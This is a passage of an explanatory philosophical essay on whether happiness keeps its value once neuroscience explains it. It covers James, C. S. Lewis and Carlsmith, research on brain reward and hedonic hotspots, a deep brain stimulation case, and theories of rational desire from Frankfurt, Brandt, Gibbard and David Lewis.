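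One of James's cases was George Fox, the founder of the Quakers. Fox wrote that near Lichfield one winter, the word of the Lord told him to take off his shoes. He walked barefoot through the town crying woe to it, and the market-place looked to him like a pool of blood. James says that Fox had the nervous constitution of a psychopath "of the deepest dye", a word that then meant a mentally disordered person more broadly. But he also says that nobody could call Fox's spiritual judgment unsound, and that everyone who confronted him, from Oliver Cromwell down to the jailers, seems to have felt his power.

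James could say both things because he distinguished existential judgements, about what a thing is and how it came about, from spiritual judgements, or propositions of value, about what it is worth. Neither kind follows directly from the other. For example, historians may establish how each part of the Bible came to be written, but whether it is a revelation depends on what counts as a revelation. If a revelation must contain no errors, the Bible probably doesn't qualify. If a revelation may be a flawed but true record of great souls in crisis, the Bible has a better claim.

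In the argument from mechanism, premise 1 is an existential judgement and premise 2 states a theory of value. James explains why people so easily confuse the two. To understand a thing, we first class it with other things, and we resent this when the thing is precious to us. A crab, he suggests, would be outraged to hear itself classed as a crustacean. Next, we look for the thing's causes. When the French historian Hippolyte Taine calls vice and virtue "products like vitriol and sugar", we feel that explaining our inner life will also explain away its significance. Keats's "dull catalogue" expresses the same resentment. James thinks this feeling is natural but does not treat it as an argument.

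James gave the name "medical materialism" to dismissing a religious state because of its bodily cause. A medical materialist would say that Fox's vision was worthless because it came from a disordered nervous system. James called this move "quite illogical and arbitrary", in a reply that Robinson quotes in a discussion of theology and the brain sciences. All mental states have bodily causes, including the materialist's scientific doctrines and his disbelief in Fox's vision. If a bodily cause were enough to discredit a state, he would have to reject his own disbelief. Since he doesn't, he must be ranking mental states by some other standard, which he needs to explain.

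James would let the critic dismiss a feeling because of its bodily cause only if the critic had already worked out a theory connecting particular bodily changes with particular degrees of spiritual value. To use this exception against happiness, a neuroscientist would need a list of brain states that go with worthless feelings. She could compile it only by first deciding, on other grounds, which feelings are worthless, so a brain scan would not support her judgment.

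A better-prepared critic might ask whether a belief's cause is related to its truth, rather than object that the cause is bodily. A woman who believes it is raining because she has looked out of the window and a man who believes it because he has a fever both rely on their brains, but only the woman's belief depends on the weather. James's reply does not protect the man's belief, or fully protect Ruth's belief that happiness is good from an evolutionary debunking argument. It does answer the charge that the feeling is merely chemical.

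According to *Introduction to William James*, James also held that the value of a religious experience lies in its quality and consequences rather than its bodily origin. He held that three things justify such an experience: immediate luminousness (how strongly it impresses the person who has it), philosophical reasonableness (whether it fits the rest of what we have reason to believe) and moral helpfulness (whether it helps people to live well).

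Ruth's happiness does reasonably well by this standard. It is vivid, it conflicts with nothing she knows about the brain, and it makes her more patient with her brother. But the standard suits religious experiences better, because people take those to reveal something. A good mood after a walk need not reveal anything, and if we value it for making Ruth patient, we value it as a means. Only how it feels bears on whether it is worth having for its own sake. Ruth accepts that it feels good but doubts whether that is a reason to want it, and James's standard rests on the assumption that it is.

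### Seeing through every value

A determined critic could accept James's reasoning and give up all her values, including whichever ones made her critical of happiness. C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, examined this position in *The Abolition of Man*, a set of lectures from 1943. He begins with a school English textbook that told pupils that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only saying something about his own feelings. Lewis thinks the word "only" will lead any schoolboy to conclude, without noticing it, that such remarks are unimportant.

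The same textbook makes fun of an advertisement for a cruise over the waters where Drake sailed. Lewis agrees that the advertisement is bad, but says two kinds of people will be immune to it. One has a real feeling for the history of the ocean and can tell when someone is faking it. The other has never been able to think of the Atlantic as more than "so many million tons of cold salt water". So if Ruth's beach no longer moves her after the course, she shouldn't take this as a sign that she now sees clearly. She may have lost the ability to respond, rather than discovered that there is nothing there to respond to.

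Lewis believed that things can deserve certain responses from us, whether or not we give them. He called this doctrine the *Tao*, after a Chinese word for the Way, and claimed to find it in Greek, Christian, Jewish, Hindu and Chinese thought. He then describes the modern objection, which applies the argument from mechanism to all of morality. Its proponents say that conscience is a natural phenomenon like any other, that we already know in principle how such phenomena come about, and that one day we will be able to produce them at will. They ask why we should go on obeying it.

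To answer it, he imagines a future group of rulers, the Conditioners, who can give later generations any conscience they please and must decide which one to produce. They can't consult their sense of duty, because they are also deciding whether to keep it. In his words, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." Nor can they rely on their concern for the survival of the species, since they know how to produce or remove that too. However far back they go, they find another motive that they have already explained.

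Lewis compares this to looking through a window, and writes that "the whole point of seeing through something is to see something through it." A transparent window is useful because the garden behind it is opaque. Someone who could also see through the garden and everything behind it would see nothing.

Ruth faces a small version of this difficulty. To find happiness arbitrary, she needs something else that she doesn't find arbitrary, perhaps her dislike of being fooled. But a mechanism produces that dislike too. If she exempts it, she is treating it as Marcus Aurelius treated virtue, and she needs to justify the exemption. If she doesn't, she has no reason left to think it better to stop valuing happiness than to continue. Lewis does allow people to criticize a principle from within a set of values, by showing that it conflicts with another that its defenders consider more fundamental. Ruth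 could use this kind of criticism, without any neuroscience, to give up a pleasure that depended on neglecting her brother.

Lewis thinks pleasure is one of the few things that would survive being explained. An impulse, such as the urge to scratch an itch, makes no claim that an explanation could show to be false. Once the Conditioners have explained away every judgement that something is good, they will still have their desires, and they will act simply for their own pleasure. Lewis regards this as a disaster, since they could rank their impulses only by strength, which would depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. But it is striking for Ruth's question that a fierce critic of explaining values away expected the desire for pleasure to outlast honour and justice. Her belief that happiness is worth having would not be safe on his account, because it is a claim that something is good.

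In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the lectures and rejects Lewis's picture of the trial. He thinks that people who regard their own values as part of nature can be judge and defendant at once without confusion. If they gained the power to stop loving joy and start loving rocks and suffering, they could refuse because the change would cut them off from the joy they love and lead them to create a world full of suffering, which they don't want. Lewis would object that they are using their love of joy to judge whether to keep it. Carlsmith agrees but sees no mistake in this, provided they don't imagine that an outside authority made the decision.

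Carlsmith also finds a tension in Lewis's fear of analysis. Near the end of the lectures, Lewis worries that analytical understanding may always be a basilisk "which kills what it sees". But he also believes that beauty and goodness don't depend on what anyone thinks of them, so a tree is still beautiful after the logger stops noticing. If Lewis is right about value, happiness would keep its worth even if an explanation of it made Ruth blind to that worth.

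Carlsmith's procedure would let Ruth keep valuing happiness. If she considers caring less about it, she can count the fact that she would probably be less happy against the change. This is a reasonable way to decide, but it proves nothing to someone who doesn't already care about happiness, and a man who loved cruelty could use the same reasoning to stay cruel. Lewis would say that this is why we need a standard beyond our own wants. Carlsmith replies that the bad consequences of having no such standard are not evidence that one exists.

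## 1954 to 2026: how the brain produces pleasure

In the 1950s, researchers began to trace the brain signals that Ruth heard about in her course. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would work to electrically stimulate certain parts of their own brains.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure and pressed a button to give it quarter-second shocks. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last one. X-rays suggested that the electrode's tip lay in or near the septal area, a region of the forebrain, but nobody verified this definitively, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*.

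Olds then let rats shock their own brains by pressing a pedal in a box, with each shock lasting up to half a second (Olds, 1958, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*). Even when the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because it was placed where they would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening. After that, they pressed it five times an hour or less. When the shock went to a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour for one site in the midbrain.

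Olds wondered whether the small box had merely produced some kind of compulsion, so he made other rats run through a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and about 12 on the fourth, although they had not yet received any brain stimulation that day to motivate them. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach brain stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured to reach food. One rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

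These results conflicted with the leading theory of reward, which held that hunger or injury overstimulates the nervous system and that a reward is whatever reduces the stimulation. Olds's rats worked to add stimulation. He also found that reward and punishment had separate sites. Of the 76 electrodes he placed to sample the forebrain and midbrain, 36 made rats seek the shock and 11 made them avoid it. He thought this pointed to a physical basis for the hedonistic view that both the pursuit of pleasure and the escape from pain drive behaviour.

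Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers in the brain", and in a later article he reported that many people regarded the rewarding regions as the brain's counterparts of the "good things of life". Norgren (2015) writes in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers suggested that such discoveries might show that pleasure is, and does, much of what hedonists had supposed.

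But a rat's pressing shows how strongly it wants the current, not how the current feels. The rat may enjoy it, or it may be more like someone who can't stop scratching a rash. In his last publication, in 1977, Olds wrote that whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common was still an unanswered question.

### Liking and wanting

In 1980 the researcher Roy Wise suggested that dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain neurons release into regions further forward, turns a sensation such as a sweet taste into pleasure. If he was right, an animal that lost its dopamine should stop enjoying sugar. Counting how often the animal pressed a pedal for sugar could not test this, since it might stop pressing because it no longer enjoyed the sugar or because it no longer wanted it.

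The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues looked at the animal's face instead. On the first day of life, a human baby responds to a sweet taste by relaxing its face and licking its lips, and to a bitter one with an expression of disgust. Apes, monkeys, rats and mice have corresponding reactions. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) describe how to score them. They ran a millilitre of weak sugar water into a rat's mouth over one minute and filmed the rat at 30 frames a second, with a mirror to show its face from below. They then went through the film frame by frame, counting tongue protrusions and paw licks as positive reactions, and gapes, head shakes, chin rubs and a few other movements as negative ones. Some movements are much more frequent than others, so they grouped them to give the rare ones equal weight.

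In this test, the experimenter puts the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, which removes the need for motivation. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that a rat that has to walk to a bowl and choose to drink will drink less if it has lost either the pleasure or the motivation, and the experimenter can't tell which. The rat's reactions also change with hunger and with what it has learned to like or dislike, so they are not a fixed reflex to sugar.

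In 1998 Berridge and a colleague reported that rats still showed their normal positive reactions to sugar after a toxin had reduced their dopamine to about 1 per cent of its usual level. In other experiments, animals given drugs that block dopamine sought food less and sometimes ate less, but their faces reacted to sweetness as before. Raising dopamine increases motivation without changing these facial reactions. For example, mutant mice with extra dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward but show no more enjoyment when they taste it.

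*Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) brings this work together with studies of people. Patients with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine, yet they rate a sweet taste as highly as other people do. People who took cocaine after experimenters suppressed their dopamine sometimes reported wanting the drug less, but didn't report enjoying it less. Some Parkinson's patients on high doses of drugs that imitate dopamine develop a compulsion to gamble, shop or pursue a hobby, but typically don't report intense pleasure from these activities.

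Berridge had also returned to the electrode experiments in 1991, when he and Elliot Valenstein stimulated a site in the hypothalamus of rats. Rats will readily press a pedal for this stimulation, and it also makes them eat. If it made food taste better, the rats should have shown more positive reactions to sugar. They ate at least four times as much as normal, but their positive reactions did not increase. If anything, they gaped and shook their heads more, as they would at something bitter. Berridge and Kringelbach grant that the current may still have produced some pleasure unconnected with the food, but they think that most of the famous "pleasure electrodes" caused wanting and not pleasure.

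By the mid-1990s Wise had withdrawn his claim that the pleasure a person feels is proportional to the amount of dopamine in the brain. Researchers still disagree about what dopamine does, but neither the wanting theory nor its major rival equates it with pleasure. The rival theory holds that dopamine is a teaching signal that marks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Berridge and Kringelbach reply that many experiments can't separate learning from wanting, because they keep the animals equally hungry or thirsty throughout, so the cue that predicts the most reward is also always the most attractive.

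Cocaine seems to be a counterexample, since it raises dopamine and people find it very pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach offer two explanations. Cocaine also leads the brain to release its own opioids, chemicals related to morphine, and these may produce real pleasure. Or some of the euphoria may be intense wanting that the user mistakes for pleasure, because everything suddenly seems attractive and worth doing. The second explanation is speculative, but it would mean that people can be wrong about whether they are enjoying themselves.

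### The sites that amplify liking

If dopamine doesn't produce liking, something else must. To find it, Berridge's group injected tiny amounts of various drugs into different places in rats' brains and then ran the sugar test. They found a few small sites, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right drug makes a rat react more positively to the same sugar.

One of these hotspots is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain to which many dopamine neurons project. In a rat, the hotspot takes up about one cubic millimetre of the structure's nearly 10. A drug that acts on opioid receptors there at least doubles the rat's positive reactions to sugar. Further back in the nucleus accumbens, the same drug halves those reactions but still makes the rat want to eat more. Extra dopamine in the hotspot increases wanting but doesn't change liking.

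Another hotspot, also about a cubic millimetre, lies at the back of the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. The two hotspots work together, since blocking the opioid receptors in either one prevents a drug in the other from enhancing liking. But only the one in the ventral pallidum seems necessary for ordinary enjoyment of a taste. A rat with damage there gapes at sugar as if it were bitter. Such damage may reduce pleasure in people too, and *Can they Feel?* mentions reports of patients who lost some or all of their capacity for it.

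Murata and Berridge added a new site in 2026, in the olfactory tubercle, a region at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smells. They injected an opioid, the peptide orexin and the drug muscimol into the inner front part of the tubercle in 13 rats, on different days. Compared with inactive fluid in the same rats, the opioid raised positive reactions to 173 per cent, orexin to 183 per cent and muscimol to 198 per cent. In 12 rats injected further to the side, none of the drugs increased positive reactions, and the opioid reduced them to 61 per cent. The evidence for this reduction is weaker because the overall test across all the drugs at that site was not statistically significant.

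The rats did not lick their lips before the sugar arrived, so the drugs didn't produce the reaction by themselves. If the reactions measure pleasantness, the drugs made a pleasant taste more pleasant. Murata and Berridge also looked for signs that the new hotspot activates the others. They found more active cells in the ventral pallidum and in part of the frontal cortex, but neither increase remained significant after they corrected for the number of regions examined. They tried only one dose of each drug and one strength of sugar water. Much of this evidence comes from Berridge and his collaborators, so it would be stronger if other groups found the same sites by other methods.

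*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* contrasts these small, easily disrupted sites with the large, robust dopamine system behind wanting, and suggests that this difference may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

### Whether the reactions measure a feeling

Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and they still do so after surgeons disconnect their forebrains. Infants born without most of the brain also react to sweetness in the usual way. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* treats these reactions as strong evidence that lower parts of the brain contribute to the experience of pleasure. But someone who thinks that feeling requires the forebrain could conclude instead that the face can react without any feeling.

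Berridge and Kringelbach put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the measurable reaction, and omit the marks when they mean the conscious feeling, which they think may need additional mechanisms. They cite experiments in which images shown too briefly to notice changed people's later behavior but not the feelings they reported. If a "liking" reaction can occur in a person without felt pleasure, it can presumably do so in a rat. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has recommended that his colleagues study only such reactions, not subjective emotion.

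But reports of pleasure have problems too. A woman who has been through childbirth may rate the same pain lower than someone whose worst experience was a stubbed toe, because her scale includes worse pain. People also tend to report what they think they ought to feel. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that reports are not always the better guide, but this doesn't mean that the reactions measure feeling. If the reactions and the feeling differ, a philosopher who cares about happiness as a feeling will want to know about the feeling.

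The best evidence for a connection comes from people, who can take the drugs and describe the result. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, gave volunteers naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of rewards such as money. The drug reduced their pleasure in the pictures more than in the symbols. It also reduced activity in several reward regions when the picture or symbol appeared, but not while they waited for it. We would expect this if opioids matter for liking and not for wanting. Still, *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* describes the human findings on wanting and liking as preliminary, in contrast to thirty years of research on animals.

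A taste of sugar is also very different from Ruth's good mood after a walk, but brain scans give some reason to think that the same machinery serves both. Food, sex, music, the company of friends and even lasting states of happiness go with similar patterns of brain activity. One part of the frontal cortex, just above the eyes, becomes less active as a person eats her fill of a food and enjoys it less, although the food hasn't changed. But a region can be active because it helps to register or remember a pleasure, without producing it. In the 1950s surgeons removed or disconnected much of the frontal lobes of thousands of psychiatric patients, and as far as anyone could tell the patients kept most of their capacity for pleasure. A more recent patient with even greater damage could still say, "I have a strong feeling of happiness".

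So the evidence doesn't establish premise 1 of the argument from mechanism, that happiness is only the output of a physical process in the brain. Neuroscientists have found several places in the brain where a drug will make a rat react more strongly to sugar, but they don't yet know what a feeling of happiness consists of. Ruth might reasonably expect them to find out, though, and she is asking what she should do if they succeed.

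### The patient who asked to be a little happier

A 33-year-old German man came closer than most people to seeing his own happiness as the output of a mechanism. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat the obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety he had suffered from for years. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues discussed his case in a 2012 paper, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", and the science writer Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus in *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*.

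The man had come to a hospital in Tübingen because his stimulator needed a new battery. Synofzik tried the device at different voltages and each time asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts he smiled broadly and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts the ecstasy was almost out of control, which frightened him. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, where both his happiness and his anxiety were roughly normal and the battery would not run down too fast.

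The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to turn the voltage up. He felt fine, but he thought he needed to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, explaining that permanent rapture might not be healthy, and that a person should leave room for moods to rise and fall so that good events can feel good. The man gave in and agreed to come back for regular checkups. He soon stopped coming, and the clinic lost track of him.

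Synofzik and his colleagues wrote that doctors need not raise the stimulation above an established therapeutic level just because a patient wants it, just as patients don't decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. Frank objects that everyone is an expert on his own mood, while few people understand their own heartbeat. The clinicians thought there was too little evidence that raising happiness by electricity would benefit anyone, especially when the operation and hospital care alone cost between $50,000 and $100,000. They did not claim that it was necessarily wrong.

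Nobody in this disagreement used premise 2, that a state which is only the output of such a process is not worth having for its own sake. The doctors worried about whether more happiness would be good for the man's health and life, not about whether happiness from an electrode was real or worth anything. The man had watched his mood follow a dial, and he still wanted more happiness. This doesn't show that his wish was rational, but it shows that someone can understand a good deal about the cause of his happiness without finding it any less attractive. Unlike someone who enters the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, he was not choosing an illusion, since he would have gone home to his ordinary life.

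He may have been confusing liking with wanting. The nucleus accumbens is involved in both, and he made his request the day after the current had made him feel wonderful. Helen Mayberg, a neurologist who treats depression with electrodes in a different region, told Frank that patients with stimulation in the reward system will "demand more and more current". A case reported in *Pain* in 1986 seems to fit her prediction. An American woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She neglected her husband and children for two years and developed an open sore on the finger she used. But the German man asked for a small increase and accepted a refusal, and his ratings and smile suggest he had enjoyed the stimulation. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer told Frank that he had never seen patients become manic from stimulation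 of a neighbouring part of the reward system, and that too much current only made them tingle as if they'd drunk too much coffee.

### What Ruth has reason to reconsider

Suppose Ruth spends an hour most evenings bidding for old china in online auctions. She feels a strong urge to bid whenever her phone alerts her to a new lot, and she has always assumed that she enjoys it. After the lecture on wanting and liking, she pays closer attention and notices that bidding makes her tense, that winning pleases her for only a few seconds, and that the parcels sit unopened in the hall. She now has a good reason to reconsider the auctions, because she was bidding for pleasure and gets hardly any. Hume gives a similar example, in which he stops longing for a fruit once someone convinces him that it tastes bad.

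The reason isn't decisive, because people can sensibly want things they don't like. Ruth might be assembling the china for a museum, in which case she could sensibly put up with tedious auctions. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* reports that Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish an ordinary desire, which has a goal the person can state, from the craving that a cue such as a ringing phone sets off. People who discover that a craving brings no pleasure often have no other reason to act on it, whereas they may have other reasons to act on an ordinary desire.

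Ruth gave up the auctions because she didn't enjoy them, not because dopamine had a part in her wanting to go, and she could have discovered the lack of enjoyment by keeping a diary. So her decision doesn't support the argument from mechanism, though a defender might reply that she changed her mind about something she wanted after learning some neuroscience and should do the same about happiness. Dopamine presumably also has a part in her wish to visit her brother, whose company she enjoys, and learning this gives her no reason to stay at home.

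Learning which cells produce liking is different. Suppose that an opioid-sensitive patch in Ruth's ventral pallidum plays the same role in her enjoyment of a walk as the corresponding patch plays in a rat's enjoyment of sugar. Like the botanist's account of Hume's fruit, this explains her enjoyment without showing that she has made a mistake. It could count against her enjoyment if pleasure also represented things in a way that might be false, for example as useful for survival, but the location of the cells doesn't settle whether it does. The patch's small size doesn't count against her enjoyment either, just as people don't think less of music because the part of the inner ear we hear with is about as big as a pea.

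Ruth could still learn from neuroscience that she was wrong about which of her states she was valuing. If Berridge and Kringelbach are right that people sometimes mistake intense wanting for pleasure, the glow she feels after a walk might turn out to be mostly eagerness for whatever comes next. She might then care less about the glow because it contained less pleasure than she had supposed, but that is a reason only for someone who still values pleasure.

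## 1971 to 1996: tests of whether a desire survives full knowledge

Suppose Ruth learns everything neuroscientists can tell her about happiness and finds no false belief behind her wish to be happy. Hume would say that reasoning can't correct her wish any further. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought she could still test it by seeing whether it survives once she knows the relevant facts and has thought about them properly. They disagreed about whether the desire itself or her approval of it has to survive, since a person can have either without the other.

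### Wanting to have a desire

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this difference its standard form in 1971, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as have a drink. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that produces her action, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

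Frankfurt needed the last definition because people sometimes want a desire without wanting to act on it. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and thinks she would understand them better if she knew what it was like to crave the drug. She wants the craving but doesn't want to take the drug.

Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug but wants to resist the craving. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that if the addict takes the drug anyway, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on.

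Ruth can use the distinction by asking whether she endorses her wish for happiness, meaning that she wants it to guide her life. If she doesn't, she resembles the unwilling addict, and each time she turns down a job inland she will feel that something other than herself made the decision.

Frankfurt was explaining what it is to be a person and to have free will. His distinction helps Ruth describe her attitude, but it can't establish whether that attitude is reasonable. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, and asked what gives it special authority over a first-order one. Ruth's reluctance to be ruled by her wish for happiness might come from quiet pride, as Hume's account of calm passions would lead us to suspect, so she needs a way to test the pride too.

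### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt offered a check that applies to any desire in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). According to Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt had noticed that many successful therapies work partly by making patients face facts. He took that part of the treatment, removed everything else, and called the result "cognitive psychotherapy". It is a test that a person could in principle undergo:

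1. Choose something she wants for its own sake, meaning that she would still want it if she put its probable consequences out of her mind.
2. Collect the available information that is relevant to the desire.
3. Have her picture this information repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
4. Exclude other influences, including the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
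5. See whether she still has the desire. If it has gone, it was irrational. If it remains, it is rational.

Brandt applied the same test to aversions. Suppose a woman has avoided all dogs since one bit her when she was four. If the aversion fades after she repeatedly and vividly pictures how dogs usually behave, it seems to have been irrational, since it depended on treating one unusual dog as typical. More ambitiously, Brandt hoped to replace the word "good" with "rationally desired" in every sentence that matters to philosophy, so that people could settle disputes about value by psychological observation.

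To test her desire for happiness, Ruth might spend ten minutes every morning for a month picturing the nerve cells behind her good moods and the ancestors who passed them on. If she still wants to be happy afterward, her desire is rational. If the desire has faded, it was irrational. Her brother might go through the same month and want to be happy as much as ever, in which case his desire is rational, even though both of them considered the same facts and neither made a mistake.

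Brandt accepted such differences because his test concerns how a particular person's desire would respond. Sennett objects that this leaves out how the desire *should* respond. A stubborn man's beliefs survive any evidence, so we don't call a belief rational merely because it survived. We also ask whether the evidence counted against it.

Brandt's definition of relevance makes the omission worse. He counts information as relevant to a desire only if thinking about it would change the desire. So if no fact about the liver affects a man's craving for whisky, facts about the liver are irrelevant to the craving, and the craving is rational. Likewise, neuroscience is relevant to Ruth's desire for happiness only if it weakens that desire. Brandt's test can't help her decide whether the facts about nerve cells are a reason against wanting happiness, because it settles that question by whether they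 weaken her desire.

Brandt knew that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no fact can remove them, and he accepted that these count as rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. An alcoholic may lose his family, job and friends, understand exactly why, and still want to drink as much as before. By Brandt's definition his desire is rational, although it seems clearly irrational. Sennett suggests instead that a desire is irrational if knowing the facts would extinguish it, rational if knowing them would create or strengthen it, and neither if knowing them would leave it unchanged.

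The desire to be happy is probably one of the hardest to extinguish. The man in Tübingen watched his mood rise and fall with the voltage of his electrodes and still asked for more happiness the next day. If Ruth's desire is as hard to extinguish, it passes Brandt's test, but so does the alcoholic's. Both desires seem to fit Sennett's third category. The fact that Ruth's desire survives the facts gives her no reason either to want happiness or to stop wanting it.

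### The diner who thought about digestion

Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), criticizes tests like Brandt's with the example of a man who likes eating in company. If the man dwelt vividly enough on what happens inside his fellow diners as they digest, he would no longer want to eat with them. By Brandt's test his desire is therefore irrational, but it is hard to see what is wrong with wanting to eat with friends.

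The man already knew that people have stomachs, but picturing his friends' digestion disgusted him, and the disgust drove out his desire for dinner parties. He had not overlooked a drawback of the parties, as he would have if a friend had been poisoning the soup. Digestion goes on whether he thinks about it or not, and it doesn't affect the conversation or the taste of the food. Hume's sceptic had made a similar observation about the lover who examines his mistress's skin through a microscope.

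The example shows that vivid knowledge can end a desire in at least two ways. It can reveal a mistake, as when the woman realizes that most dogs don't bite, or it can set off a reaction unrelated to any mistake. Brandt's test cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases someone pictures the facts and a desire disappears.

The diner's disgust might wear off with repetition, just as a medical student who can't face lunch after her first dissection may eat heartily after her twentieth. A month of cognitive psychotherapy might then restore his desire for company. But that desire would count as irrational after three sessions and rational after thirty, even though he had the same facts before him throughout. Brandt could insist on using the final result, but he would have no reason to think it more accurate unless he already thought the disgust was irrelevant.

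For Ruth, the diner is the most useful example in this literature. If a month of picturing nerve cells left her indifferent to happiness, she would have to rule out that the pictures were merely dreary before concluding that she had faced the truth about it. She could ask which of her beliefs about happiness turned out to be false. She could also stop picturing nerve cells for a while, without forgetting what she has learned. If her desire came back, she would have some evidence that the pictures, rather than the knowledge, had weakened it.

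### David Lewis and imaginative acquaintance

In 1989, the American philosopher David Lewis proposed a test that handles the diner's case better. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he counts a thing of the right kind as a value exactly when we would tend to value it in ideal conditions. This definition is incomplete until he explains what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

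Lewis identifies valuing something with desiring to desire it. Merely desiring it is not enough, since an addict may desire his euphoria and still hate desiring it. Something is a value if we would desire to desire it under ideal conditions, which for Lewis means the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether a quiet life in the country is a value, a city-dweller would imagine living it as thoroughly as he could, including the long winter evenings, and then notice whether he wanted to want it. He might wish he liked the quiet even if he still preferred the city.

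The diner's pleasure in company can pass this test. Imagining digestion has spoiled his appetite for dinner parties, but he may well wish he still had it. If he does, and would still wish it once he was as fully acquainted with such parties as he could be, then dining with friends is a value, even though he can't bear the thought of it now.

Lewis asks for acquaintance with the thing itself, which suggests that Ruth should test her desire for happiness by imagining being happy. She might imagine the lightness after a walk, an afternoon without worries, and perhaps whole years like that, a life she already knows well. She need not imagine her nerve cells, because a happy person is not acquainted with them. Someone might object that *full* acquaintance should include what happiness consists of. But by that standard, full acquaintance with a dinner party would include digestion, and Lewis's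 test would be harder to tell apart from Brandt's.

Ruth must also make sure that she wants the desire for the right reason. If a billionaire offered her a fortune to develop a passion for counting blades of grass, she might want the passion, but only for the money. Similarly, she might want to go on wanting happiness because cheerful people get on better at work. Happiness would then be useful to her, but by this kind of test it is worth having for its own sake only if she wants the desire apart from what it would bring her.

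Lewis's question about who "we" are has no obvious answer in Ruth's case. Most people who imagined a happy life would surely want to want it, but a strict ascetic might not. If "we" includes only people with dispositions like Ruth's, then what is a value for her group may not be a value for the ascetic's. If Ruth and the ascetic belong to the same "we", their disagreement makes it doubtful whether happiness is a value for that group.

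### Whether anyone could be fully informed

Brandt's and Lewis's accounts both depend on what a person would want under conditions that nobody has been in. David Velleman (1988) examined Brandt's requirement that the person consider "all available relevant information". He argued that people can represent the same fact in different ways, which may affect them differently. Ruth could picture her brain as a wiring diagram or as a storm of light. If only the storm fills her with wonder, the facts alone do not determine what she would want after picturing them, and requiring her to picture them vividly does not settle which picture she should use.

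David Sobel raised a different difficulty in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To judge what kind of life is best for her, Ruth would need to know what each possible life is like for the person who lives it. One is her present life by the sea, and another might be that of a nun who entered her convent at sixteen, has lived there ever since and doesn't think about her own happiness. Ruth can't experience the nun's life as the nun does while remembering the sea. She might live the two lives in turn, forgetting each one before beginning the next, but to compare them she would have to recover both sets of memories at once. It is not clear that the memories would stay accurate when combined.

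Even if someone could know all this, her opinion might not matter to Ruth. Murphy (1999) reports Connie Rosati's argument that learning enough to assess possible ways of life would change a person so much that her new desires would have no authority over her former self. A woman who remembered a thousand lives might find Ruth's walks too slight to care about, but an adult may feel the same about a child's favourite game, and that gives the child no reason to give it up. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, adds that what a fully informed person wants may depend on her age, since people's tastes change for reasons other than learning. The same information might make Ruth want different lives at 18, 50 and 85.

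### The best reply for informed desire

People who defend these theories can point to a problem with abandoning them. Loeb (1995) notes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that if what is good for Ruth had nothing to do with anything she could ever want, it would be unclear why she should take any interest in it. Raibley quotes Peter Railton, who thought it an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose it might fail to engage him even if he were rational and aware. But what Ruth wants in ignorance can't settle what is good for her, as the glass of petrol shows. Some connection with informed desire therefore seems hard to avoid, and the question is which one to choose.

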